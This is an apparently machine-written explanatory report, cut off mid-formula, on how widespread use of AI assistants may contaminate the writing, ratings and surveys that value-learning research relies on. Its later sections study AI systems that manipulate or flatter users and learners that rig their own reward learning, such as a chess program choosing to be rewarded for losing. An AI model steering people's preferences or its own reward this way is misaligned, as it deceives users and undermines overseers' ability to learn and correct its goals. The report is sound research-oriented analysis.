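# How widespread use of AI assistants affects the human data that value learning relies on

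## The argument and the data it is about

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want. Developers would have a system infer what people value from their writing, choices, ratings and answers to questions, instead of giving it a written list of values to follow. More than a billion people have taken up AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which help them write, choose and make up their minds. If the assistants change what their users write or want, a system that later tries to learn human values will learn from data that earlier AI products have altered.

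The case for learning values begins with the difficulty of specifying them by hand. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a very capable machine whose only task is to cure cancer. Nothing in that instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. He also discusses an older proposal to build a system that seeks out signs of happiness in human faces and voices. He argues that such a system would do best by manufacturing huge numbers of easily made puppets with happy expressions. If puppets were forbidden, it would turn to the next easiest workaround. Programmers faced a milder form of this difficulty when they wanted software to identify cats in videos. Writing a rule for this is close to impossible, so they trained recognition programs on labelled examples. Soares considers doing the same with outcomes that people have labelled good or bad.

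A program of this kind depends heavily on its examples. Soares retells a machine-learning parable about a classifier trained to spot tanks among trees. The photographs of empty woods were taken on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy one, so the classifier learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. He warns that a similar mistake about values could be dangerous and hard to notice. He was mainly concerned with examples that nobody had thought to include. AI assistants could create a different problem, where examples are plentiful but part of the pattern in them comes from the assistants.

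### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much a system has to learn depends on what people want from it. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, described two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow, and over months or years it might follow quite different subgoals from hers because they served her real aims better. At the narrow end, the AI learns the subgoals and instrumental values (things a person wants as a means to something else) she has now. For example, it learns that she wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a bug without creating new ones. It may correct only those slips that she would recognise as mistakes.

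Rohin Shah, who compiled a series of essays on value learning, distinguishes ambitious from narrow value learning somewhat differently. In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), he defines ambitious value learning as inferring the criteria by which people judge situations to be good, then applying those criteria to new situations. He thinks this is especially hard because people have not yet developed criteria for situations they have never seen. He defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in a limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to unfamiliar circumstances. An algorithm that works out which food someone likes is very narrow, while one that works out her life goals and helps her reach them is much less so.

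The two definitions differ slightly, since Christiano's depends on what the system learns and Shah's on how widely it behaves well. A program that only copies a person's actions in one task counts as narrow value learning for Shah, but a commenter on his essay read Christiano's definition as excluding it. Shah replied that he thought the two definitions described the same thing in different ways. For this report, it is enough that both treat ambitious value learning as learning people's long-term values well enough to judge situations that no one has yet faced, and narrow value learning as learning the near-term goals and instructions that a person has in a limited task.

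The ambitious version remains a research proposal. Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, an announcement for a Cambridge reading group, calls it the "traditional" agenda of AI safety, which is to learn all of human values and then give them to an AI to maximise. Shah observed in 2019 that nearly all the practical work aimed at the narrow version. The narrow version's main product today is the assistant that follows its user's instructions, whether a chatbot, writing aid or agent. A recent example is the "dot", a personal agent inside ChatGPT. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a product announcement of December 2026, OpenAI promises that dots "learn what matters to you", and its examples are near-term goals in limited tasks, such as noticing a rise in an internet bill or watching for apartments within a budget.

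### The kinds of value data

Value data means any record from which a system might infer human values. There are five main kinds, and a learner would use each differently.

Text is the most plentiful kind of human data. Language models trained to predict the next word in enormous collections of writing pick up regularities in what people praise, excuse and condemn. A value learner could treat letters, reviews, novels and court judgments as evidence of what their authors approve of and why.

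Inverse reinforcement learning uses people's observed choices to find a reward function that would explain them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, which scores what happens, and the system searches for behaviour that earns a high score. If someone regularly walks past the nearest grocer to reach one farther off, the inferred reward function should reflect something she values about the second shop. Shah notes that early algorithms were meant only to match the behaviour they observed. As he explains in *What is ambitious value learning?*, the ambitious version would extract a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, good enough for an AI to serve people's interests better than they do themselves. This would require some account of human error, because otherwise the method would treat people's mistakes as evidence of what they want.

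Comparison ratings come from people who look at two answers and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most present assistants, developers first collect many such picks. They then train a second program, the reward model, to predict them by giving each answer a score *r*, and finally they train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. A common form of the reward model sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

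1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If raters split evenly between a blunt answer and a diplomatic one, the model learns a difference of zero between the two scores. If months of using assistants have accustomed the raters to diplomatic answers, so that 60 in 100 now prefer them, the learned difference becomes about 0.4. Hiring ten times as many raters with the same habits would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise. Ratings are appealing, as Shah points out, because people can often judge behaviour they could not produce themselves, so a system that learns from ratings can outperform the raters.

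In a survey, researchers ask the same questions of a sample of people chosen to represent a population. A learner can use the answers as targets. For example, if 70 per cent of a country's respondents say they would pay higher taxes for cleaner air, a model of that country's values should reproduce that figure. The learner can also use the answers to check conclusions drawn from text or behaviour.

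Deliberation leaves records too, such as the transcripts of a citizens' assembly or a person's stated view before and after a long discussion. Christiano gives deliberation a large role. He suggests that even where a system cannot infer what someone wants in distant matters, it might learn enough to help her think, by removing errors and giving her time and advisers. Her values could then be defined as what she judged valuable after this help. A commenter on Shah's essay on ambitious value learning proposed a similar two-stage process. The AI would first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out what they value, and would then learn their values only from lives that went that way. The proposal requires that, apart from the help people wanted, no strong optimising force act on them in the meantime.

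Shah's analysis of ambitious value learning assumes unlimited data, including observations of how a person would act in any simulated environment, even with false memories of her life so far. A real learner would have only the five kinds of record above and whatever people add to them. Christiano expects AI systems to keep gathering data and questioning their users as the relations between people and AI change, but those users will have used assistants for years.

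### How many people use assistants

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, puts the company's "collective" audience at 1.2 billion weekly users. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said on stage that day that ChatGPT alone had that many. If each user is a separate person, that is about one in seven people worldwide. In early December, dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reported the same total, along with more than 100 million paying subscribers.

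The number of users has grown quickly. At OpenAI's 2025 conference, Altman said it had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025 (Willison, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025). All these figures are the company's own counts and exclude its competitors, and a weekly user may have asked one question or a hundred. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), though customers and weekly users aren't directly comparable.

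People also use assistants for a wider range of tasks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports how Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product work on ChatGPT, describes the change. He said that early use was mostly help with writing and coding, and that over the past year people have brought questions about health, money, products and other people. Agents can also act for users. Dots, for example, can draft emails, order groceries and book restaurants, so some of the messages and purchases in a person's records now start with software. The user still has to confirm each payment.

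### The five premises

The worry about value data can be set out as five premises.

1. Assistants change what their users think, want or write.
2. The changes are large, lasting or shared enough to matter.
3. The changes enter the records that a later value learner would use.
4. Nobody can remove them afterwards.
5. Ambitious alignment, meaning the building of AI that acts on people's long-term values in situations no one has yet faced, needs those records.

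The argument's conclusion is that deploying narrow assistants now degrades the evidence available for ambitious alignment later. An assistant could have this effect without malfunctioning, deceiving anyone or serving a hidden purpose, even if it did exactly what each user asked. The argument therefore applies to narrow alignment work that succeeds as well as to work that fails.

An everyday example shows how the premises connect. A shopkeeper learns that the council plans to replace the parking bays on her street with a cycle lane. She is uneasy, mostly about deliveries. Objections are due by Friday, so she asks an assistant for a firm but polite letter and gets one in a minute. The draft covers deliveries, but it also mentions older customers who cannot walk far and ends by proposing a six-month trial. Neither of these points had occurred to her, but she likes both and sends the letter.

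By the standard of narrow value learning, this is a success. It is also an instance of the first premise, because the letter differs from the one she would have written alone, and she may now favour a trial when before she only wanted the vans to be able to stop. One shopkeeper's change of mind would not affect a model of human values. The second premise applies if she still proposes trial periods two years later in another dispute, or if thousands of people in similar disputes receive drafts that propose one. A learner would then infer that many people like trial periods, and reading more letters would only strengthen that inference. This is shared influence, in which one source pushes many people in the same direction, and averaging over people does not remove it.

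Her view then enters several records, as the third premise requires. The council publishes the objections online, where a developer's software may collect them as training text. The same month, she ticks "trial period" on a residents' survey. She also gives the draft a thumbs-up, which may go into the assistant maker's store of ratings. All of these are influenced value data, meaning records that would have been different if their authors had not used AI assistants or encountered their output. Years later, nothing on the letter shows which sentences originated with her. She has forgotten, and no unaided version exists for comparison, so the fourth premise seems to hold, at least for this letter.

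For the fifth, suppose a much more capable system has to plan streets for vehicles that do not exist today. If it must learn from records of old disputes what people cared about when they competed for space, it will learn a preference that came partly from an earlier assistant. If it can do without those records, perhaps by asking residents to think the matter through afresh, the assistant's influence on the shopkeeper's letter matters much less.

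The first three premises are empirical. Researchers can assign some people to use an assistant and others to go without, measure how their opinions or prose differ, and check months later whether the difference has lasted. They can also look for traces of assistants in published text, ratings and survey answers. The fourth is partly empirical, since it depends on which older records survive and how well anyone can detect an assistant's influence on a text. It is also partly theoretical, since it depends on what a learner can infer from behaviour when it takes into account that something has influenced that behaviour. The fifth is mainly a question about alignment strategy. Christiano himself expected narrow assistants to help people form and carry out ambitious plans of their own, and if he is right, the old records may matter less. The first premise also raises a conceptual question, because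 calling the shopkeeper's new opinion a distortion, rather than a good idea she was glad to have, presupposes some notion of what her values would have been without that influence.

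## What uninfluenced values could mean

One objection to the whole argument is that nobody has ever had uninfluenced values, so there was never an uninfluenced record for assistants to erode. Parents and schools shape what children care about, advertisers try to make people want things, and search engines affect which pages people see first when they are making up their minds. Even if the shopkeeper had written her letter without help in 2015, her upbringing, her newspaper and the first page of search results would still have influenced it.

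*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gathers much research that supports the objection. Aristotle thought that moral education should train people's desires through habit, and schools and health agencies still try to change what people want. Digital platforms also influenced their users before assistants arrived. In an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users, researchers shifted the emotions people expressed by altering what their feeds showed. In another, before the 2018 US elections, people who lost access to Facebook followed less news and became less politically polarised. Posts from those years were therefore also influenced by software, though of a different kind.

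### Preferences formed when someone asks

Some psychologists go further and doubt that people have a settled preference on many questions before someone asks them. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of experiments on this. In one, visitors to a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave two chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten in 12 of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. The experimenters later asked each person the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the long shot.

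David Grether and Charles Plott, both economists, designed experiments with real incentives to discredit this result, and still found it. Others eventually removed it, but only in markets where people traded repeatedly, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on sums of money when they name a price, and give more weight to the odds when they choose. The same reversal occurs with topics closer to what a value learner would study. In one experiment, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41 per cent reversed their preference in this way.

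Slovic limits the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and environmental policies. He argues that people have no "master list" to read from for these choices and form a preference on the spot. Lichtenstein and Slovic's later book of the same name, *The Construction of Preference*, adds that people may use any available cues, including misleading ones. A review article, *Values and preferences*, cautions that "constructed" has several meanings, and that if it only means sensitive to context, all preferences are constructed.

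This weakens the idea that an assistant overwrites an existing preference. The shopkeeper probably had no view about six-month trials until the draft mentioned one. But the source of the cues still matters. A hundred polling firms that each word a question differently will push answers in different directions, whereas an assistant that gives most of its users similar cues will influence them in similar ways. Slovic also thinks that some ways of constructing a preference are better than others. He quotes the advice that survey designers should work as architects, "not as archaeologists", and help respondents build a view they can defend. A record can therefore be better or worse evidence of someone's values even if outside cues influenced everything in it.

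### Four baselines

To call a record contaminated is to compare it with some alternative. At least four alternatives are available, and they give different verdicts.

The historical baseline is what people valued before assistants existed, which for most purposes means before the end of 2022. Any later change counts as contamination, whatever caused it. This baseline is practical because a developer can apply it by checking dates. But values also change without assistants. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that values differ between generations, partly because people's core values reflect the conditions of their early lives. A record that stops in 2022 would soon fail to represent the current population.

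The historical baseline would also preserve preferences that people formed under bad conditions. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a poor basis for social policy, even when they are widespread and people hold them about their own lives. She describes a woman who put up with her husband's abuse and did not know at the time that he was violating her rights. Suppose an assistant tells someone in this position that the law protects her, and she stops accepting the abuse. The historical baseline would treat her old preference, rather than her new one, as uninfluenced.

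The counterfactual baseline is what a person would value now if she had not used assistants. It sets aside changes that would have happened anyway and isolates the assistant's effect. The term influenced value data already relies on this comparison, and randomised experiments can estimate the difference. Kanwal and Tran give a formal version. Let θ(t) stand for a person's preferences at time *t*. The assistant's influence at that time is

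Δ(t) = *d*(average θ(t) with the assistant, average θ(t) under a baseline policy)

where *d* is some measure of distance and each average runs over the ways events could unfold. They would cap both the influence at each step and the total over time. If the shopkeeper's support for the cycle lane would be 4 out of 10 without the assistant and 5.5 with it, the influence is 1.5.

The formula doesn't specify what replaces the assistant. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and these could give quite different results. The result also depends on who stops using assistants. If only the shopkeeper does, her neighbours and newspapers still use them, so comparing her with users will miss any influence that reaches her second-hand. The size of a change doesn't show whether it was good, since a sound argument and flattery could both produce 1.5.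 Because the formula compares averages, the result would be zero if half the possible conversations moved her up three points and the other half moved her down three.

The endorsed-process baseline concerns how a value formed. A value is contaminated if it was influenced in a way the person would reject if she understood it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) offers some ways to identify such influence. It separates rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons, from manipulation, which typically bypasses her ability to reason. It also considers how visible the influence is, who benefits and how much power each side has. Unnoticed influence is not always contamination. The paper describes German motorways where painted lines get closer together before a hazard, so that drivers feel they are speeding up and slow down. Most drivers would presumably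 approve of this if they knew about it.

The philosophy of adaptive preferences, which people form in response to what is available to them, explains why it might matter how a preference formed. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) starts from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He thinks so only because he cannot have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Someone who judged only by satisfied wants would miss this and see no loss. A preface to the reissue adds that if wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, and they would give no guidance. A value learner could face the same problem. Suppose a patient cannot get a doctor's appointment, asks an assistant instead, and comes to feel that she never much liked doctors. Her later choices would suggest that she prefers the assistant.

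In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey distinguishes Elster's complaint, which is about autonomy, from the objection that Nussbaum and Amartya Sen raise. Some philosophers think Elster's complaint applies to too many preferences. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and uses the person's own appraisal as the test. This test is close to the endorsed-process baseline and has the same weakness. Nussbaum's example shows that people may approve of a preference because they lack the idea that would lead them to question it.

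The reflective baseline is what a person would value after ideal reflection, with full information and as much time to think as she needed. Influence contaminates a record of her values if it moves the record away from this baseline, and improves the record if it moves it closer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses modest versions of this idea, in which an AI system serves the preferences someone would have if she were better informed, and more demanding ones such as coherent extrapolated volition, which appeals to what humanity would endorse on reflection. The paper finds it far from clear how to put the demanding versions into practice. The baseline defines contamination but doesn't help anyone detect it, because nobody has a record of what people would value after ideal reflection.

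### Five cases

The table applies the four baselines to five ways an assistant might affect someone. Each entry shows whether, by that baseline, her values or the record of them have been contaminated.

| Case | Historical | Counterfactual | Endorsed process | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It corrects her spelling | No | No | No | No |
| It gives her a sound argument and she changes her mind | Yes | Yes, unless she would have met the argument elsewhere | No, if she would accept how it chose the argument | No, if the change survives reflection |
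| Its autocomplete tilts her essay and she does not notice | Yes | Yes | Very probably | Only if the tilt leads away from her considered view |
| Its flattery hardens a view she already held | Yes, in strength but not direction | Yes, in strength but not direction | Probably | Yes, if she becomes less able to reconsider |
| She has grown up with assistants | Undefined for her as an individual | Yes, to an unknown extent | Unclear | Unclear |

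The spelling correction is the easy case, but it shows that value data can be influenced without being contaminated. The corrected letter is influenced in the strict sense, but it is as good a guide to what she cares about as the uncorrected one.

The baselines disagree most about opinions changed by sound arguments. A learner that discarded every opinion an assistant had changed would discard cases in which people had corrected a mistake or noticed someone they had overlooked. The shopkeeper's concern for customers who cannot walk far may be one of these. But an assistant can also mislead with sound arguments. If it gave her three good reasons for a trial period and left out three equally good reasons against it, each argument would be rational persuasion, but the overall case would be one-sided. She might reject the process if she knew about the omissions, and she has no easy way to discover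 them.

Autocomplete may change what a writer's essay says without changing her mind. She might accept a suggested sentence because it is fluent and her deadline is close, even if it doesn't quite match what she believes. A value learner that reads the essay would then be wrong about her values, even though they are the same as they would have been without autocomplete. Asking her again would help correct that error, but it would not help if autocomplete had changed her values, so the two problems need different remedies.

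The effect of flattery is easy to miss because she would give the same answer before and after if a survey only asked whether she is for or against the cycle lane. Only questions about how strongly she holds her opinion, or what would change her mind, would reveal the difference. On the reflective baseline, this may matter even if her opinion is correct, because praise has given her no new reason for it and may have made her less willing to listen to anyone who disagrees.

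### People who change and people with no earlier self

A child who grows up with AI assistants is the hardest case, because she has no earlier, unassisted self for comparison. Under the historical baseline, her values could only be compared with somebody else's, such as her parents'. The counterfactual baseline is what she would be like after a different childhood, and the more that childhood differs from her real one, the less anyone can say about it. Under the endorsed-process baseline, she can look back at age 20 on how she grew up and approve or disapprove, but the same childhood shaped the standards she would use.

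Adults have a milder version of this problem. Gabriel and colleagues draw on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative choices, such as becoming a parent or choosing a career, which teach people things they could not have learned beforehand and change what they value. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to have a child, hears sound reasons on both sides, and has one. Ten years later she is glad she did, but she might have been equally glad if she had decided against it. Because she would endorse the process that shaped her values either way, her endorsement gives no reason to favor one outcome over the other. Gabriel and colleagues also mention Farbod Akhlaghi's argument that people have a right to find out who they will become by making such choices, and that even honest, rational persuasion may fail to respect this right.

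Her interests at different ages then have to be weighed against one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Richard Pettigrew and Paul on how hard it is to decide how much past, present and future selves should count. Suppose that at 30 she rates her career at 8 and family life at 3, and at 40 she reverses the ratings. With equal weights, career and family life tie at 5.5, and giving either self slightly more weight decides the question. The historical baseline in effect gives all the weight to the self who existed before assistants. One of Kanwal and Tran's tests gives it all to the final self, by asking whether that self would endorse how things went. They acknowledge that the answer depends on when the judging takes place. The test could also reward a system for shaping the final self to judge leniently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic worry, that dividing someone into selves at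 different times ignores what makes her one person.

Parents have always made these decisions for children who had no earlier self to consult, and most people think parents have the right to do so. Gabriel and colleagues note that relationships can justify influence: a parent may have a duty to build up a child's self-esteem that a stranger does not have. It is hard to say where an assistant that a child has used daily since the age of six falls between parent and stranger. It may have as much of the child's attention as a parent does, but the company that trained it does not know her.

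### Governing influence

Two of these works accept that people's values never form in isolation but still distinguish between kinds of influence. Kanwal and Tran consider it implausible to stop AI systems from influencing preferences, so they propose five constraints on how the systems do it. An assistant should avoid setting a person's immediate wants against her deeper commitments, leave her on a path she would later endorse, keep its influence within limits, avoid adding to her factual errors, and preserve her options when it is unsure what she wants. The proposal is a sketch that has not been tested on real users, and it leaves others to choose the limits, the distance measure and the baseline policy. Kanwal and Tran also concede that comparison with no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves discrimination, addiction or violence, because leaving her alone would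 preserve the harm.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences come from values and reasons, and that other people help to form them. A parent's concern for her child, for example, would not exist without their relationship. The researchers therefore propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with an agreed ideal of a good assistant rather than with its user's current preferences. Such an assistant would let the user's values change through exploration, reflection or choice, without manipulating or restricting them. They admit that there is no obvious way to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

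If developers followed rules like these, records made with assistants would be better evidence under the endorsed-process baseline, but would still count as influenced under the counterfactual one. Rules adopted now would not improve the letters, ratings and survey answers that people have produced since 2022.

### How assistants differ from older influences

The objection is correct that no record of human values is free of influence, but new influences can still distort the record in new ways. The question is whether assistants introduce distortions that schools, newspapers and search engines did not.

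An AI assistant's influence is more concentrated than that of parents. Parents influence one household, and their errors vary across millions of households, but a leaning in one widely used assistant can appear in a great many records at once. Mass media also concentrate influence. In many countries, a handful of television channels once reached most homes. Broadcasting was in one respect more uniform, because everyone watching a channel saw the same programme, while an assistant adapts its answers to each user and may encourage opposite opinions in two neighbours.

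Developers also choose the direction of an assistant's influence, at least in part, through the training data, the instructions they write and the answers they reward. Newspaper owners, advertisers and governments that set school curricula do much the same. But rivals and historians can read what a newspaper prints, while an assistant gives advice in private conversations whose records mostly stay with the company. Some of an assistant's influence may also be unintended. Gabriel and colleagues warn that manipulation can arise from a badly specified training objective or from a design meant to keep people engaged.

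Assistants also write part of the record themselves. A television campaign might have persuaded the shopkeeper to ask for a trial period, but she would have had to put the request in her own words, which would have shown something about how far she agreed. Before AI assistants, ghostwriters and campaign groups' form letters also supplied people's wording, but only for a small share of what people wrote. Form letters are also easy to recognise because they are nearly identical.

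The feature with the least precedent is that the model learning people's values may be derived from the one that influenced them. Newspapers changed their readers' opinions but were not later used to find out what those readers valued. Search engines and recommendation systems come closer, since they learn from clicks that their own rankings helped to produce. With assistants, a developer may train a new model partly on an earlier model's output, or on text and ratings from people who used it. If the earlier model favoured trial periods, the new one may start out biased towards inferring that people want them, and thousands of letters may then seem to support that inference. Someone checking the new model's conclusions might take its agreement with the data as confirmation, when both had inherited the preference from the same assistant.

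## What can be inferred from influenced behaviour

A learner that finds thousands of letters asking for trial periods has to estimate how many people would have wanted one without an assistant's suggestion. The letters reflect both what people value and what the assistant suggested, but the learner has only the combined result. Whether it can separate the two influences depends on what other information it has.

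### A hidden push in a survey

Suppose 40 per cent of a population support a policy, meaning that they would support it if nobody used AI assistants. Sixty per cent of people use an assistant, which persuades one in six of its opposing users to change sides. Users and non-users had the same opinions to begin with. Out of every 100 users, 60 were opposed and 10 of those switch, so support among users rises to 50 per cent. Among non-users it stays at 40. Support in the whole population is

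0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46%

A polling firm that questions 1,000 people at random will probably get a figure close to 46 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / *n*), where *n* is the number of respondents, so the interval runs from about 42.9 to 49.1 per cent. With 1,000,000 respondents, the interval narrows to between 45.9 and 46.1 per cent, but it is still centred on the wrong figure. A poll of 100 people would have an interval from about 36 to 56 per cent, which includes the true figure.

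Nothing in the total reveals the problem. A society with no assistants and true support of 46 per cent would give the pollsters the same results at every sample size. In general, if *s* is true support, *u* is the share of people who use the assistant and *m* is the share of opposing users it converts, then

observed support = *s* + *u* × *m* × (1 − *s*)

The survey supplies only the left-hand side, so even if the firm knows that 60 per cent of people use the assistant, it cannot find *s* without knowing *m*. If the assistant converts nobody, true support is 46 per cent. If it converts one opposing user in ten, true support is about 42.6 per cent, and if it converts one in three, true support is 32.5 per cent. If it instead talked one in six of its supporting users out of their view, true support would be about 51 per cent.

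Errors that vary from person to person are usually less of a problem than errors many people share, because they mostly cancel out in an average. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 10, and each person's mood typically moves their answer by two points, up as often as down. The average of 1,000 answers will typically be off by about 0.06 of a point, and the average of a million by 0.002. If an assistant also raises every user's rating by one point, and 60 per cent of people use it, both averages will rise by 0.6.

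Errors cancel out only if they have no common direction, and they can fail to cancel even when no assistant is involved. If one person in ten accidentally ticks the wrong box on a yes-or-no question, 40 per cent support will be recorded as 42 per cent, because opponents outnumber supporters and so make more of the mistakes. A pollster who knows the error rate can easily correct this.

### Wants, mistakes and behaviour

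Inference from behaviour depends on this kind of knowledge about how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observation alone cannot supply it. They split the explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts. A reward function *R* describes what she wants, and a "planner" *p* turns her wants into actions, with all her biases and mistakes. Her policy π, which specifies what she would do in every situation, is then

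*p*(*R*) = π

Even a learner that knows a person's policy π perfectly, and so would gain nothing by watching her for longer, cannot recover her reward function *R* from π alone. For any reward function, some planner would turn it into the same behaviour. A woman who drinks coffee every morning might like coffee and be good at getting what she wants, or hate it and be consistently bad at avoiding it. Without further assumptions, no course of action is safe for the learner. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its shortfall from the best achievable reward at least half the largest possible.

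When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails when inferring what a person wants from her behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation, and find three absurd explanations among the simplest. One is that she wants nothing in particular and would behave this way whatever she wanted. Another is that at each moment she wants to do exactly what she does. The third is that she wants to avoid what she does and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

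A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. For example, it may have to describe how irrelevant numbers change what she will pay for goods, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture. They have stronger support for a related result, that every sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length, with all her wants reversed and a planner that reverses them back. A system that chose the counterpart would predict her behaviour perfectly and work against everything she cared about.

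A value learner has to separate a person's reward function from their planner correctly, because it will pursue the reward function without the planner. Physics has a similar ambiguity, since many combinations of laws and starting conditions would fit any set of observations. That ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants predictions, because any combination that predicts correctly will do.

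People infer what others want every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They also suggest that it may help to look at how someone reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident betting that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but an observer who saw her calculation and knew what each part of it meant could tell which she wanted.

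An assistant adds another unknown, which is how it influenced the person's behaviour. The shopkeeper may have asked for a trial period because the assistant gave her a new want, because it led her into a mistake about how to get what she already wanted, or only because it wrote the sentence. There is less basis for a shared assumption about an assistant's effects than about ordinary human failings. People have long experience of those failings, and psychologists have measured many of them, but developers keep replacing assistants, so nobody has comparable experience of them.

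Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related case, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They model this by adding a variable to each situation that records whether an outside influence has overridden the person's behaviour. A learner can then represent the explanation that the person's preferences stayed the same but the influence led her to buy things that don't satisfy them. It can also represent the explanation that she truly wants the product whenever she is under that influence, and both explanations fit her behaviour. Real purchase records seldom include such a variable.

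This ambiguity can be exact. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the outcomes. In one version, she misreads a fixed share of the outcomes. If an option works 40 per cent of the time and she mistakes one failure in ten for a success, she will act exactly like an unbiased user whose option works 46 per cent of the time, as long as both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. The arithmetic is the same as in the survey, 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, classifiers trained to tell biased users from unbiased ones did no better than chance.

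The bias in this model is the user's own, though an assistant's influence could enter the equations in the same place. Biechy and colleagues also show that intervention can reveal some biases. To test whether a user discounts evidence against what she already believes, an observer can make her favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, the two became easy to tell apart after 16 to 27 rounds. The test can reveal nothing about some fixed biases, and it is not known which interventions would reveal the kind in the 40 and 46 per cent example. Biechy and colleagues have not tried the method on people. They concede that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and think developers should never fabricate outcomes.

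### Learners that can steer the answer

A deployed assistant can also affect the people it learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that learns its reward function while already trying to maximise it. Such a system may have an incentive to steer its learning towards a goal that is easy to achieve.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Pursuing banking brings a reward of 10 and pursuing medicine a reward of 1. If the parents are known to agree, it makes no difference which one the child asks. Their shared opinion is a fact about the world, and asking reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this uninfluenceable. Formally, after a history *h* of actions and observations, the probability that *R* is the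 right reward function is

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*)

where the sum runs over every way the world might be, μ. The system's actions affect what it finds out about the world, but they cannot affect which reward function is right in a given world.

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. The child can then choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. This process is riggable, meaning that the reward function the system can expect to learn depends on how it acts. A reward-maximising child will ask the mother, even if asking her loses it one point under either goal, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. If the child knows that both parents will say doctor, it may do best by asking neither. In a simulation of this case, the system went straight for the banker's money, because until it asked, it could treat banking as having a 50% chance of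 being the right goal.

Even an unriggable process can be manipulated. For example, a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and the program gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded for losing instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win earns the reward, so by the formal definition the program has not rigged anything. But it will choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

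Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. If people tell a system to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now, it can put its own function there. If they tell it to maximise the function that would have been there had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. The counterfactual baseline becomes the system's instruction, so in the survey the assistant would go by the 40 per cent who would have supported the policy without it. Someone would still have to estimate that figure, whereas the simulations specify what would have happened. The method also requires people to settle a great deal in advance, since a process they can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

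The definition covers only influence by the system that is learning. Suppose a developer trains a new model next year on this year's survey. The new model cannot change answers that people have already given, so its learning could be uninfluenceable in the formal sense. It would still learn 46 per cent, because the earlier assistant had already influenced those answers. The problem becomes harder over repeated rounds, because each new model affects the answers that its successor learns from.

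### Preferences that change with the system's actions

Even a learner that knew exactly who had switched sides, and why, would have to decide which of their opinions to act on. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem. The standard model of reinforcement learning has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. They add the person's cognitive state θ, which includes whatever affects her judgement of outcomes, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and the person:

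T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

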